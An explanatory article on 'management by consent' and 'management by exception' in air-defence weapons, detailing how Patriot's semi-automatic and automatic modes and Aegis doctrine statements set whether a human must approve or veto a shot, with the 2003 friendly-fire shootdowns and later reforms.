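# Management by Exception and Management by Consent in Weapon Engagement Modes

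## What the two modes are and how an engagement unfolds

Many air-defence weapons, which combine a radar, a computer and interceptor missiles or guns, can carry out most of an attack on an incoming aircraft or missile without human help. The engagement mode is the setting that determines whether the weapon needs a person's approval to fire. Under management by consent, the system proposes an engagement and fires only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it fires unless the operator vetoes the engagement. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, has both modes, which the Army calls semi-automatic and automatic respectively. On a ship with Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart, the commander can choose different settings for different kinds of threat.

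Suppose a battery's radar detects an object forty kilometres away, descending fast towards the airfield the battery defends. The object does not answer a radio challenge, and the computer labels it a missile and puts it at the top of the operator's list. The operator is on an unrelated call to headquarters and does nothing. Under management by consent, no interceptor launches because the operator has not approved it. If the object is a missile, it hits the airfield, and if it is a friendly jet with a dead transponder, it lands there. Under management by exception, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, so an interceptor launches and either destroys the missile or kills the jet's pilot.

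If the operator had looked up in time and judged the object correctly, both modes would have given the same result. They differ in the default, which is what the system does if the operator does nothing. A late answer has the same effect as no answer, because approval is useless once the interceptor can no longer reach its target.

A wrongful engagement is firing on a friendly, civilian or non-existent target. A missed engagement is failing to fire in time on a real threat. An attentive operator can make either error in either mode, such as by approving a shot at a friend or vetoing a shot at a missile. If the operator does not respond, only a missed engagement can happen under management by consent, and only a wrongful one under management by exception.

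| Engagement mode | Who must act | Default | Error that silence can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | The operator, to make the system fire | No shot | Missed engagement |
| Management by exception | The operator, to stop the system firing | Shot | Wrongful engagement |

### The steps of an engagement

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) divides a Patriot engagement into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Other air-defence weapons follow much the same order, though the division of labour between crew and computer varies.

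An engagement begins with detection. The radar sweeps the sky, and the computer links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed and course. The crew does little at this stage except choose where the radar searches. A track may not correspond to a real object. Hawley describes a false ballistic missile track that a Patriot system reported in 2003 because of electromagnetic interference. The definition of wrongful engagement therefore has to include targets that do not exist.

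Classification and identification come next. Classification is deciding what kind of object a track is (an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile), which the computer does largely from the way the object moves. Identification is deciding whose it is. A computer can classify a track correctly and still misidentify it, since friendly and hostile fighters fly in much the same way.

The main electronic aid to identification is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The weapon's interrogator sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should send back the correct reply. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, the pilot may have switched it off, or somebody may have loaded the wrong codes. Airliners carry civil transponders,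 which do not answer the encrypted military challenge. So crews also draw on flight plans, agreed air corridors and reports from other units. In Hawley's account, the radar detects and classifies in the early stages, and people contribute by applying outside information and context.

The crew must then decide whether the object is hostile and whether it is a valid target under the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when they may use force. They may not be free to decide alone. Hawley shows a battalion headquarters coordinating several Patriot control stations, with an Air Force authority above it that grants permission to engage. An operator's approval can therefore be the last of several, each of which takes time.

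During weapon assignment, the computer calculates which launcher can reach the target, where the interceptor would meet it, and how late the launch can be. The crew can still intervene by holding fire or taking launchers out of readiness. After Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready again. Not firing became the default even though automatic mode fires by default, so the mode switch alone does not reliably show what the system will do if the crew does nothing.

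The engagement mode changes the authorisation step. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. Even under management by consent, one person may make the decision and another fire the missile. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), Patriot's tactical control officer is responsible for identification and the engagement decision, while a tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile.

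After launch, the interceptor manoeuvres towards the target, and in both modes the operator has a final opportunity to abort it in flight. This opportunity may last only seconds, and if the threat is real, aborting can eliminate the chance of a second shot.

People can act at almost every stage of an engagement, but the mode governs only one of those stages. Errors from earlier stages carry over in either mode. If the computer has labelled a friendly jet a missile, an operator deciding whether to approve the shot sees the same wrong label as an operator deciding whether to veto it.

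### Where the terms come from

Management by exception started in the factory office. In *Shop Management*, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) pitied the manager "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, each of which he thinks he must initial or stamp. This manager was practising something close to management by consent, though Taylor had no name for it. Taylor recommended the reverse, which he called the "exception principle". An assistant first goes through summary reports and points out whatever departs from past averages or standards, whether especially good or especially bad, which leaves the manager free to think about policy. The principle already had its own entry in the contents of the earlier paper version of *Shop Management*, and *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the general idea back to Henry Towne's work in 1886.

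Researchers on supervisory control applied the idea to machines in the mid-1970s. In supervisory control, a machine can sense, decide and act by itself for short periods, while a person oversees it and occasionally steps in to redirect it or take over. Dekker and Woods point out that Taylor's scheme carried over conveniently, with the computer taking the place of the assistant who sifts the reports and the operator that of the manager.

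The analogy to weapons is loose. Taylor's manager read about work already done and could correct problems the following week, whereas an operator with a veto has to object before the interceptor reaches its target. The manager also had somebody to point out the exceptions. A weapon's computer can list the tracks it is about to engage, but it cannot mark the ones it has misidentified, because if it could recognize those errors it would have identified the tracks correctly.

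In their study of air traffic control, Dekker and Woods call unexpected behaviour in the process itself an anomaly, and use "exception" for a judgment about how well somebody else is handling the situation. In air defence, a strange-looking track would be an anomaly. The exception that an operator must catch would be a track that the system is about to treat wrongly, even though it may look ordinary on the screen.

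"Management by consent" comes from research on airliner cockpits. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Billings's 1991 description of it as an approach that requires the pilot's involvement, and hence some awareness of what the aircraft is doing. The automation pursues its given goals but needs the pilot's agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, an early example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enabled it. Under the alternative, management by exception, the automation flew the whole mission unless the pilot objected. Researchers saw from the start that consent had to be informed, and that pilots might come to give it as a formality.

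By 2004 the two terms were being applied to weapons. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list "management by consent or exception" among the questions to ask about Patriot, a system that the lecturer conjectured was "virtually unstudied" in terms of human supervisory control. The choice between the modes matters more with weapons, because a pilot who consents to a descent can level off a minute later, while a crew that consents to a launch can undo it only while the missile is in the air.

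### Two neighbouring levels of automation

Engineers often place the modes on a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* examined how a human operator and a computer could share the work of running remotely controlled submarine vehicles at depths that divers could not safely reach. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers options, at level 3 a shorter list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

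The two engagement modes sit in the middle of the scale. At level 5, in the wording of *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), the computer "executes that recommendation when and if the human approves", which is management by consent. At level 6 it "allows a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution", which is management by exception. Although the modes are only one level apart, they have opposite defaults. If the human stays silent, the machine does not act at any level up to 5, but from level 6 upwards it does.

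Level 6 fits a weapon less neatly than level 5 does. In air defence, the "restricted time" is whatever remains after subtracting the time needed for computer processing and the interceptor's flight, rather than a countdown chosen by a designer, as the phrase suggests. Against a fast missile, that may be very little. As it approaches zero, the operator can only learn of the shot, which is level 7, even though the selected mode has not changed.

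A single level also describes only one step of an engagement. Patriot's computer classifies tracks by itself in both modes, so a crew in semi-automatic mode works at level 5 for firing and at a much higher level for identifying the object. Dekker and Woods also object that the list of levels leaves open how a human should decide whether and when to intervene, which is most of the work for an operator whose only role is to veto.

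### In the loop and on the loop

Outside engineering, most people describe the distinction by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch defined these terms in 2012, as quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026). A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. On these definitions, management by consent puts the operator in the loop and management by exception puts the operator on it. Military writers use both sets of terms. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a 2021 essay from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, favours "active" management by consent over "reactive" management by exception, except where almost no time remains.

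The match is imperfect because writers define the loop differently. Hawley uses "in-the-loop control" only for arrangements in which people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. An operator who only approves the computer's proposals is in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition, but arguably not by Hawley's. One ship can also be in both conditions at once. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an Aegis commander can choose one type of autonomy for one expected threat and a setting with more human involvement for another.

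DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". He objects first that a human's place depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a Patriot operator is on the loop if it covers a single shot in automatic mode, but the crew is in the loop if it covers the whole watch, including the choice to switch to automatic. He also objects that the terms don't specify how much involvement counts.

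Wilson and colleagues are blunter, calling the indiscriminate use of loop language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it lets people present a system in a good light without showing what the human in it does. They note that "on the loop" usually means a human could intervene but does not have to. They also argue that most decision systems contain no loop in the engineer's sense, in which information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back out. That argument applies poorly to weapons, because an air-defence battery plainly does contain such a loop. But their practical advice fits weapons well. They want designers to ask, among other things, whether the machine acts unless halted or requires a positive instruction.

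That question distinguishes the two engagement modes. DiNapoli's first complaint does not apply to it, because it concerns one identifiable step and has a definite answer. His second complaint still applies, because knowing the default does not reveal whether the operator had ten seconds or two, or whether the display showed why the computer had classified the track as a missile. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system puts forward, and treats passive monitoring as insufficient. Management by consent gives the operator the power to allow a shot, while management by exception gives the operator the power to override one. Whether the operator understands the track well enough to use either power depends on training, the display and the time left.

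## How Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes work

During an air battle, a Patriot battery's weapon operators sit in one truck-mounted shelter, the engagement control station. The station controls the radar and up to eight launchers, all of them unmanned. A battery needs about 90 soldiers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, but only two to four of them work in the shelter.

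Much of the public detail about how the two modes work comes from the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for the early crews. The Army has since upgraded the consoles and software, so the manual is a better guide to the logic of the modes than to the current displays.

The shelter has two main consoles, one for the tactical control assistant and one for the tactical control officer. The assistant fires, and the officer guards against shots at friendly aircraft. A third soldier runs the radios. Each console has a map-like display of tracks and an area for tabular data. To act on a track, an operator selects it ("hooks" it, in Patriot jargon) and presses a switch such as FRIEND, HOSTILE or ENGAGE.

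The most important table has two halves. The left half shows the to-be-engaged queue, which lists the tracks the computer rates as most threatening, in the recommended firing order. The right half lists the tracks at which the battery has already fired. The computer re-sorts the queue every second, but the order on the screen doesn't change until the operator presses a switch to refresh it. A blinking track number is the only sign that the order has changed.

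A similar shelter at battalion level, the information and coordination central, controls up to six batteries but has no radar of its own. A tactical director and an assistant sit at its consoles and split the work much as the battery crew does. In the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later manual chapter, the directors at battalion and brigade settle identities over one voice circuit while their assistants handle engagements over another.

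### The identification mode is a separate setting

Patriot also has an identification mode, which is easy to confuse with the engagement mode because it too can be automatic or manual. It determines whether an operator or the computer labels a track as friendly, hostile or unknown. Under manual identification, every track starts as unknown and an operator has to give it an identity. Under automatic identification, the computer assigns the identity by scoring each track.

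The score depends on criteria the unit enters beforehand, such as safe-passage corridors, prohibited areas and a minimum safe speed. A track gains points for behaving as a friendly aircraft should, such as keeping to a corridor, and loses points for breaking a rule, such as entering a prohibited area or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer adds up the points and assigns the matching label. Crews cannot change individual point values, but they can choose among three sets of values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. A valid reply to the encrypted IFF challenge overrides the total and makes the track a "true friend" in either identification mode. An operator can also overrule the computer's label.

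The U.S. Army preferred automatic identification because it expected the computer, given well-chosen criteria, to label tracks faster and more consistently than people, which would free the crew to study unusual cases.

Whether the computer can fire automatically on a track labeled hostile also depends on the weapons control status, a restriction that higher headquarters sets for all of a battery's airspace or for particular blocks of it. The table shows which tracks the computer may fire on without approval in automatic mode.

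| Weapons control status | Hostile track | Unknown track | Friendly track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No | No | No |
| Tight | Yes | No | No |
| Free | Yes | Yes | No |

In automatic mode, the computer's role depends on the identification setting and the weapons control status. With manual identification and a status of tight, the computer fires only after someone in the battery or above it has marked the track hostile. This is close to management by consent, though the person approves the identification rather than the shot. With automatic identification and the same status, the computer decides that the track is hostile and fires on it. With a status of free, it can fire on a track that nobody has identified.

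### The same target in both modes

Suppose the computer has labelled an approaching aircraft hostile. It works out which defended place the aircraft threatens and how long the battery can afford to wait:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − interceptor's flight time

If the aircraft is 60 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach the aircraft, the battery has 35 seconds to launch. A negative result means the aircraft could reach the airfield before the interceptor reaches the aircraft. The console also shows a release time, which in semi-automatic mode counts down to when the aircraft is close enough for a shot with a good chance of a kill.

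In semi-automatic mode, the tactical control assistant works down the queue and should fire on each target after its release time reaches zero but before its time to last launch reaches zero. The assistant hooks the track and presses ENGAGE. The computer rejects the command if no launcher is available, if the track's identity or the weapons control status rules out the shot, or if it cannot find a valid intercept point. Otherwise it picks a launcher, reserves the radar time needed to guide the missile and sends one last IFF challenge, which it skips if the IFF equipment is out of service. It then launches the missile unless it receives a valid encrypted reply.

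If the battalion is directing the fight, two people in separate vehicles must approve an engagement. The battalion's assistant presses ENGAGE, which brings up an alert on the battery's console. The battery's assistant acknowledges the alert, which hooks the track, and then presses ENGAGE too.

Automatic mode uses the same queue, calculations and final IFF challenge as semi-automatic mode, but nobody has to press ENGAGE, so the release time counts down to the launch itself. The unit can also set an "operator override time" of between 0 and 30 seconds, which is the minimum time a target must spend in the queue before the computer fires. A dash next to the release time means that only this review period is holding back the shot. The unit therefore partly determines how long the crew has to veto a shot against an aircraft.

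If the override time in this example were ten seconds and the aircraft were already within good range when it joined the queue, the computer would launch after ten seconds. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would have 35 seconds to approve the same shot. A crew can therefore have much less time to veto a launch than to approve one, because the computer takes the first good shot, while a crew can wait for the last useful one. After a mistaken launch in automatic mode, the crew could still destroy the missile in flight if it noticed the error in time.

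Automatic mode also omits some of the judgement that the U.S. Army expected of its operators. When a hill might hide the target from the radar before the interceptor arrives, the computer marks the track with an M. The Army advised operators to hold off on such targets if they could, but the computer does not delay the shot in automatic mode. However, it does apply the unit's limits on missile use, which the battalion's assistant has to remember in semi-automatic mode. If an interceptor misses, the computer puts the target back up for evaluation, so in automatic mode it can launch a second interceptor without anyone pressing anything.

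### Stopping an engagement

An operator can prevent a launch in several ways. The most direct is to issue a HOLD FIRE, CEASE FIRE or ENGAGE HOLD command, any of which makes the computer drop the target at its final check. Relabelling the track as a friend has the same effect. Switching the airspace to weapons hold stops all automatic fire there. A crew can also make its launchers unavailable, as units did in 2003.

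Two other controls look like vetoes but are unreliable. DROP TRACK deletes the computer's record of the target, but if the aircraft is still in the search area, the radar will probably find it again. Under automatic identification, pressing the UNKNOWN switch clears the old label and lets the computer assign a new one, which may well be the same. An operator who doubts a hostile label could easily press this switch, because the operator considers the track unknown.

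In the 1987 system, one way to abort a missile in flight was to turn off the radar with a switch called RADIATE DISABLE. This destroyed every missile the battery had in the air, including any on their way to real enemies, and left the battery with no search, tracks or IFF until somebody turned the radar back on.

### Ballistic missiles

The 1987 manual's engagement rules cover aircraft. Patriot began as an anti-aircraft weapon, and the Army deployed its first upgrade against short-range ballistic missiles in July 1988, according to CSIS. Ballistic missiles are harder to engage in semi-automatic mode. Hawley considers the steps involved too complex and quick for a person to take part in directly.

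Crews could apparently set the mode for ballistic missiles separately from the mode for aircraft. Hawley writes that some batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which implies that ballistic missiles had their own setting. This looks like a sensible compromise, since no friendly aircraft flies like a ballistic missile and automatic fire against ballistic missiles should therefore not endanger them.

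But the compromise works only if the computer classifies tracks correctly. If it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, it applies a rule that the crew never meant for aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, reports that Patriot's automated logic sometimes misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests before 2003. In 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado that the system had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 that it had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

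### A mode built for nuclear war

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the logic of automatic mode came from. The engineer said it was adapted from the logic in Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on one conversation, but it would explain why Patriot's two modes differ so much. Hawley describes semi-automatic mode as a small step up from Hawk, the Army's previous air-defence missile, and automatic mode as a jump.

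Safeguard was designed to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer mostly fought the battle by itself. Hawley thinks that was reasonable in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot works much lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, where the computer has far more chances to misclassify or misidentify a track. Hawley says the Army adopted the mode anyway because it was available and because a mostly automated defence might have been useful in some Cold War battles.

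Hawley's main objection is that the logic was brittle, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The scoring system can fail this way when, for example, a friendly jet comes home with battle damage. Its transponder is dead, it has left the safe corridor to take the shortest route, and it appears suddenly at low altitude. Each of these facts can count against it, and the computer adds them up as separate signs of hostility even though they all have the same innocent cause. A person who had heard the pilot's distress call would see that at once, but the computer's score doesn't take the call into account.

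A crew in semi-automatic mode could see the same wrong label, but someone would have to act on it before a missile launched. The early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

The second objection is that operators have too little control in automatic mode. Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it is running. The 1987 manual lists many ways to influence that logic, including the corridors, the protected areas, the sets of points, the weapons control status and the override time, but units would enter most of these before the fight. An operator could change some of them during it, though such a change would usually affect a whole block of airspace or every track in it. For one doubtful track with a few seconds to go, the operator's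 choice was more or less to let the shot happen or stop it. The operator could not tell the computer to give less weight to its own label for that particular track.

Hawley accepts that automatic mode is necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who insisted on approving each shot could not keep up. A crew in automatic mode can also fall behind if it trusts the computer too little and keeps interfering. This concession matters for any argument about banning the mode because it comes from one of its most persistent critics. But it covers only attacks by many missiles at once, and perhaps single ballistic missiles with very short flight times. It gives no reason to leave automatic mode on for aircraft, or during quiet hours when a crew could manage each track by hand.

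### From caution to reliance

The usual history of automatic mode, which is largely Hawley's, begins in the 1980s, when the Army first fielded Patriot and its guidance was not to use the mode. In *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter to the editor in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley dates this official position to around 1985 and says it lasted until the 1991 Gulf War.

This account does not fit the U.S. Army's own manual from February 1987, four years before the Gulf War. In it, the Army called automatic mode the "preferred engagement mode" because it expected future conflicts to be so intense. It had large numbers of attacking aircraft in mind, not ballistic missiles. The policy may have changed between 1985 and 1987, or the manual's writers may have disagreed with those who issued tactical guidance. Hawley does recall a school of thought in the Army that favoured automatic mode from the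 start. Since the manual dates from the time and Hawley's account is a recollection, the Army was probably less united in its caution than Hawley suggests.

During the Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scuds, which are crude ballistic missiles. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war far too pleased with Patriot and went on to rely on automatic mode without good reason. The evidence for that confidence was weak. CSIS notes that early praise for Patriot's performance gave way to controversy, and that later studies could not settle how many Scuds it had stopped.

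In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about the known problems of people supervising automated systems, and he urged its system and training developers to be more cautious, without success. After the war, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, on the common assumption that a more automated system needs less skill to run. Operator training did not cover test results that showed misclassified tracks. The culture that developed around Patriot was, in a phrase Hawley quotes, one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

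By 2003, the reliance on automatic mode had several causes, including the switch itself. Hawley's 2007 review, which is clearer on this than the later account, describes operators gradually moving from controlling the weapon to supervising it as each upgrade added a little more automation, while training and procedures changed little.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and the other two hit friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Hawley gives this as a fratricide rate of 18 percent. This is a share of Patriot engagements and doesn't measure the danger to an individual pilot, because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries safely. The nine successes are the best combat evidence in the same record that Patriot's automation worked against the targets for which people most wanted it, though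 nine is a small number.

### After 2003

The Air Force has operational control of Army Patriot units, and its first response to the second shootdown was to withdraw their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only with specific approval from the Air Force's controlling authority. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery could get permission. Patriot made no more launches in that phase of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting.

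The crew needed approval from someone outside the vehicle, regardless of how the mode switch was set. This was management by consent in its strictest form, and having the approver elsewhere made the usual drawback of consent extreme. According to Hawley, the Air Force still kept engagement authority for all Patriot shots as of 2017.

The Defense Science Board, an outside panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended a more moderate change. In a passage that Hawley quotes from its otherwise classified report, the board said Patriot should move towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on. SpaceNews reported other causes from the report's summary, including poor combat identification systems and an inability to combine data from Patriot's radar with data from other sensors. More human involvement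 would not fix either of those problems, because operators would be making more decisions with the same poor information.

The Army also tried to improve the information. In 2006 it tested a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at the battalion command post, modelled loosely on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship. If the test went well, this team would take over the decision to fire from the small crews in the shelters. The Army expected more people with a wider view of the airspace to recognise more errors, if they could do so fast enough. Hawley, whose team observed the test, reports that the unit was inadequately trained beforehand and that friendly shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent during the test. Because of the poor training, the test is weak evidence about whether the new centre was a good idea, but it suggests that reorganising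 the decision was not enough.

By 2017 the Army had added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, and trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003. Instructors taught them to question the computer's classification and look for evidence against it, nearly the opposite of the earlier culture. But courses had not become much longer, and the Army still moved people out of the control station before they had become really proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the crew's official role. Hawley wrote in 2011 that the Army was backing away from using the fully automatic mode, "albeit slowly".

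The main technical change since then is the Integrated Battle Command System, a newer command system that lets a Patriot battery complete an engagement with targeting data from other sensors. According to CSIS, a 2019 upgrade made the control station compatible with it and also brought new consoles and better IFF equipment. In December 2019 the Army used the system to intercept two cruise missile targets, and in August 2020 it shot down two more during a user test. The system addresses the complaint that sensors could not share data. A second radar at another angle might expose a false track before anybody fires on it, which would help a crew in either mode but does not determine which mode the crew should use.

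Little is public about which mode crews used in 2025 and 2026. Under the 1987 manual, each unit's standing procedures determined the mode, and none of the later sources indicates a single rule for all batteries. CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision requiring a person. This fairly describes semi-automatic mode but omits automatic mode. The war in Ukraine has included the kind of attack for which Hawley would accept automatic fire. The Ukrainian Air Force says Patriot intercepted a salvo of six Kinzhals, Russian air-launched ballistic missiles, over Kyiv on 16 May 2023. CSIS does not report whether the crew approved each shot.

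## How Aegis doctrine settings give approval in advance

The crew of an Aegis ship enters rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, into a computer called Command and Decision. Each rule that deals with weapons has its own engagement mode setting, so no single switch sets the mode for the whole ship. One rule can let the computer fire by itself on low, fast missiles while another makes it wait for a person's approval before firing on aircraft. A US military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes entering doctrine statements by hand as a way to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

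A captain who activates a doctrine statement that lets the computer fire has consented in advance to every engagement that fits the statement's conditions. An operator in Patriot's semi-automatic mode judges one track at a time, whereas the Aegis captain judges the rule, perhaps weeks before any track meets it.

### A doctrine statement and two tracks

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that sets the ship's response to a track that meets a list of conditions. Montgomery's Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine* (2019) lists the available conditions, drawing on a 1987 article by John Gersh. They cover the track's position (range, bearing, altitude), movement (course, speed, whether it is approaching and how close it will pass), identity and IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

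The doctrine statements that ships use are not public, so the numbers in this example are invented. If an air track is within 15 nautical miles, is on a bearing between 300 and 360 degrees, is below 500 feet, is closing at 500 knots or more, and is not identified as friendly or neutral, the system is to fire two missiles at it.

| Condition | First track | Second track |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 nautical miles | 12 miles: met | 12 miles: met |
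| Bearing 300° to 360° | 330°: met | 330°: met |
| Below 500 feet | 50 feet: met | 50 feet: met |
| Closing at 500 knots or more | 540 knots: met | 490 knots: not met |
| Not friendly or neutral | Unknown: met | Unknown: met |
| Response under this rule | Two missiles | None |

Both tracks could be the same type of missile, with one flying a little slower. A person at the console would probably treat them alike, but the rule applies only to a track that meets every condition. In Patriot's identification score, by contrast, an innocent-looking feature can offset a suspicious one. The crew could still engage the second track by hand, or another statement might cover it. The captain could also lower the speed condition to 450 knots, which would cover the second track but also a larger number of friendly jets.

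The closest published example comes from the Ship Self-Defense System, a related system for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) includes a sample statement with a column for each weapon. To trigger the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range interceptor, a track must be in the air, come from radar, travel at 500 knots or more and have given one invalid response to the encrypted IFF challenge. The system may then fire two missiles automatically. The sample leaves altitude and closest point of approach blank. It sets the identity threshold at "unknown", so a ship using it could fire on a track that nobody had identified, as a Patriot battery can when its weapons control status is free.

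### Four settings, and who has to act

Public accounts describe four settings for firing: manual control and three types of doctrine.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Work through the firing solution and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Complete the solution and fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Press the fire button |
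| Auto-Special | Prepares the engagement and launches | Nothing, but a person can stop it |

Auto SM (short for Auto-Standard Missile, after the ship's main interceptor) is management by consent, although its name suggests that it is automatic. Only Auto-Special is management by exception.

Official and scholarly sources support most of this table. Calfee (2003), in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, lists Auto-Standard Missile and Auto-Special as the two kinds of weapons doctrine. Calfee, a naval officer who interviewed Aegis instructors for this thesis, writes that weapons doctrine can bring a missile to the point where someone only has to press the button, or can complete the engagement, depending on how the crew has programmed it. This confirms both behaviours, but Calfee does not mention Semi-Auto or explicitly match either name to either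 behaviour.

Accounts also differ over how much the Navy uses Auto-Special. Montgomery writes that Navy doctrine puts a deliberate human break before every engagement. Captain Pete Galluch, a former commander of the Navy's Aegis training centre, has described Auto-Special as a setting for "kill or be killed" situations, in which a dozen people on watch could not keep up with the incoming missiles. These accounts are compatible if Montgomery is describing normal practice and Galluch an emergency. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. This is correct about what the system can do, but it leaves out how rarely captains allow the system to do it.

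### The fire inhibit switch

Even in Auto-Special, the computer cannot launch a missile while the fire inhibit switch is off. Montgomery describes a physical key switch that enables or disables the ship's vertical missile launchers. In some accounts it covers all of the ship's weapons, so its exact scope is uncertain. With the key out or turned to red, the computer cannot send a firing voltage to the launchers. Turning the key to green enables them. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons from the combat information centre, turns the key when the captain gives the order.

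In a demonstration at the training centre, Galluch's team activated Auto-Special with the key at red. When a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered the key to green, and the computer launched a missile within seconds. The tactical action officer then immediately turned the key back to red. In another run, the team let the missile launch and then destroyed it in flight.

The ship's setting put it under management by exception, but its default was management by consent, because nothing would have launched unless the officer turned the key. Patriot units had the same combination in 2003 because they kept their launchers on standby. If a captain expected a large raid and left the key at green, the crew would have only a veto under the same doctrine statement. The setting and the key position together determine the default, so a complete account of an engagement includes both.

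Navy training material shows a similar layering on its ships generally. *Weapon Posture 1*, a course slide in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, describes a posture that allows automatic tracking and engagement at the commander's discretion. According to its notes, however, the ship cannot fire in this posture, or in the two less ready ones, until operators take further action. A companion slide in the same archive recommends adding a "tactical" posture for heightened readiness.

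### Writing and testing the rules

Work on the statements begins months before a ship deploys. A doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work with Aegis considers the mission and the intelligence, then recommends statements to the captain. According to Montgomery, operators collect the characteristics of likely threats in the region and write both general and threat-specific rules. They should update these when the ship changes regions, because rules written for one country's missiles may work poorly against another's.

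Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates this in written orders to the tactical action officer on watch. Crews sort their doctrine statements into packages, some for when there is time to examine each threat and others for saturation attacks. The captain can bring up a whole package with one button. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as the statements were ready.

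When the ship arrives in a region, the crew tests the doctrine statements against real traffic. They turn the key to red or remove it, activate the doctrine, and watch whether anything in the area would have caused the ship to fire. They also check how the statements overlap. The engineers of the Ship Self-Defense System used the same method at a test site ashore. Prengaman and colleagues describe counting false self-defence actions during each day's operation, with no weapon launches.

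A test with no false firings only puts an upper limit on how often a doctrine statement would cause them. If false firings occur at random, at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. The test therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/T. After 72 hours without a false firing, the true rate could still be one a day.

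The test also samples peacetime traffic, so the crew can't use it to rehearse for wartime conditions such as damaged aircraft, jamming, and an enemy trying to look harmless.

### What a captain approves

The case for approving a class of targets in advance is that people think better when no missile is coming. The board can spend an afternoon debating a speed threshold, test it on recorded tracks and ask someone who knows the region. An operator with seconds left has no time for this. Calfee credits weapons doctrine with reducing human error as well as reaction time, which is plausible, since a gun battle nearby will not cause a computer to misread an altitude.

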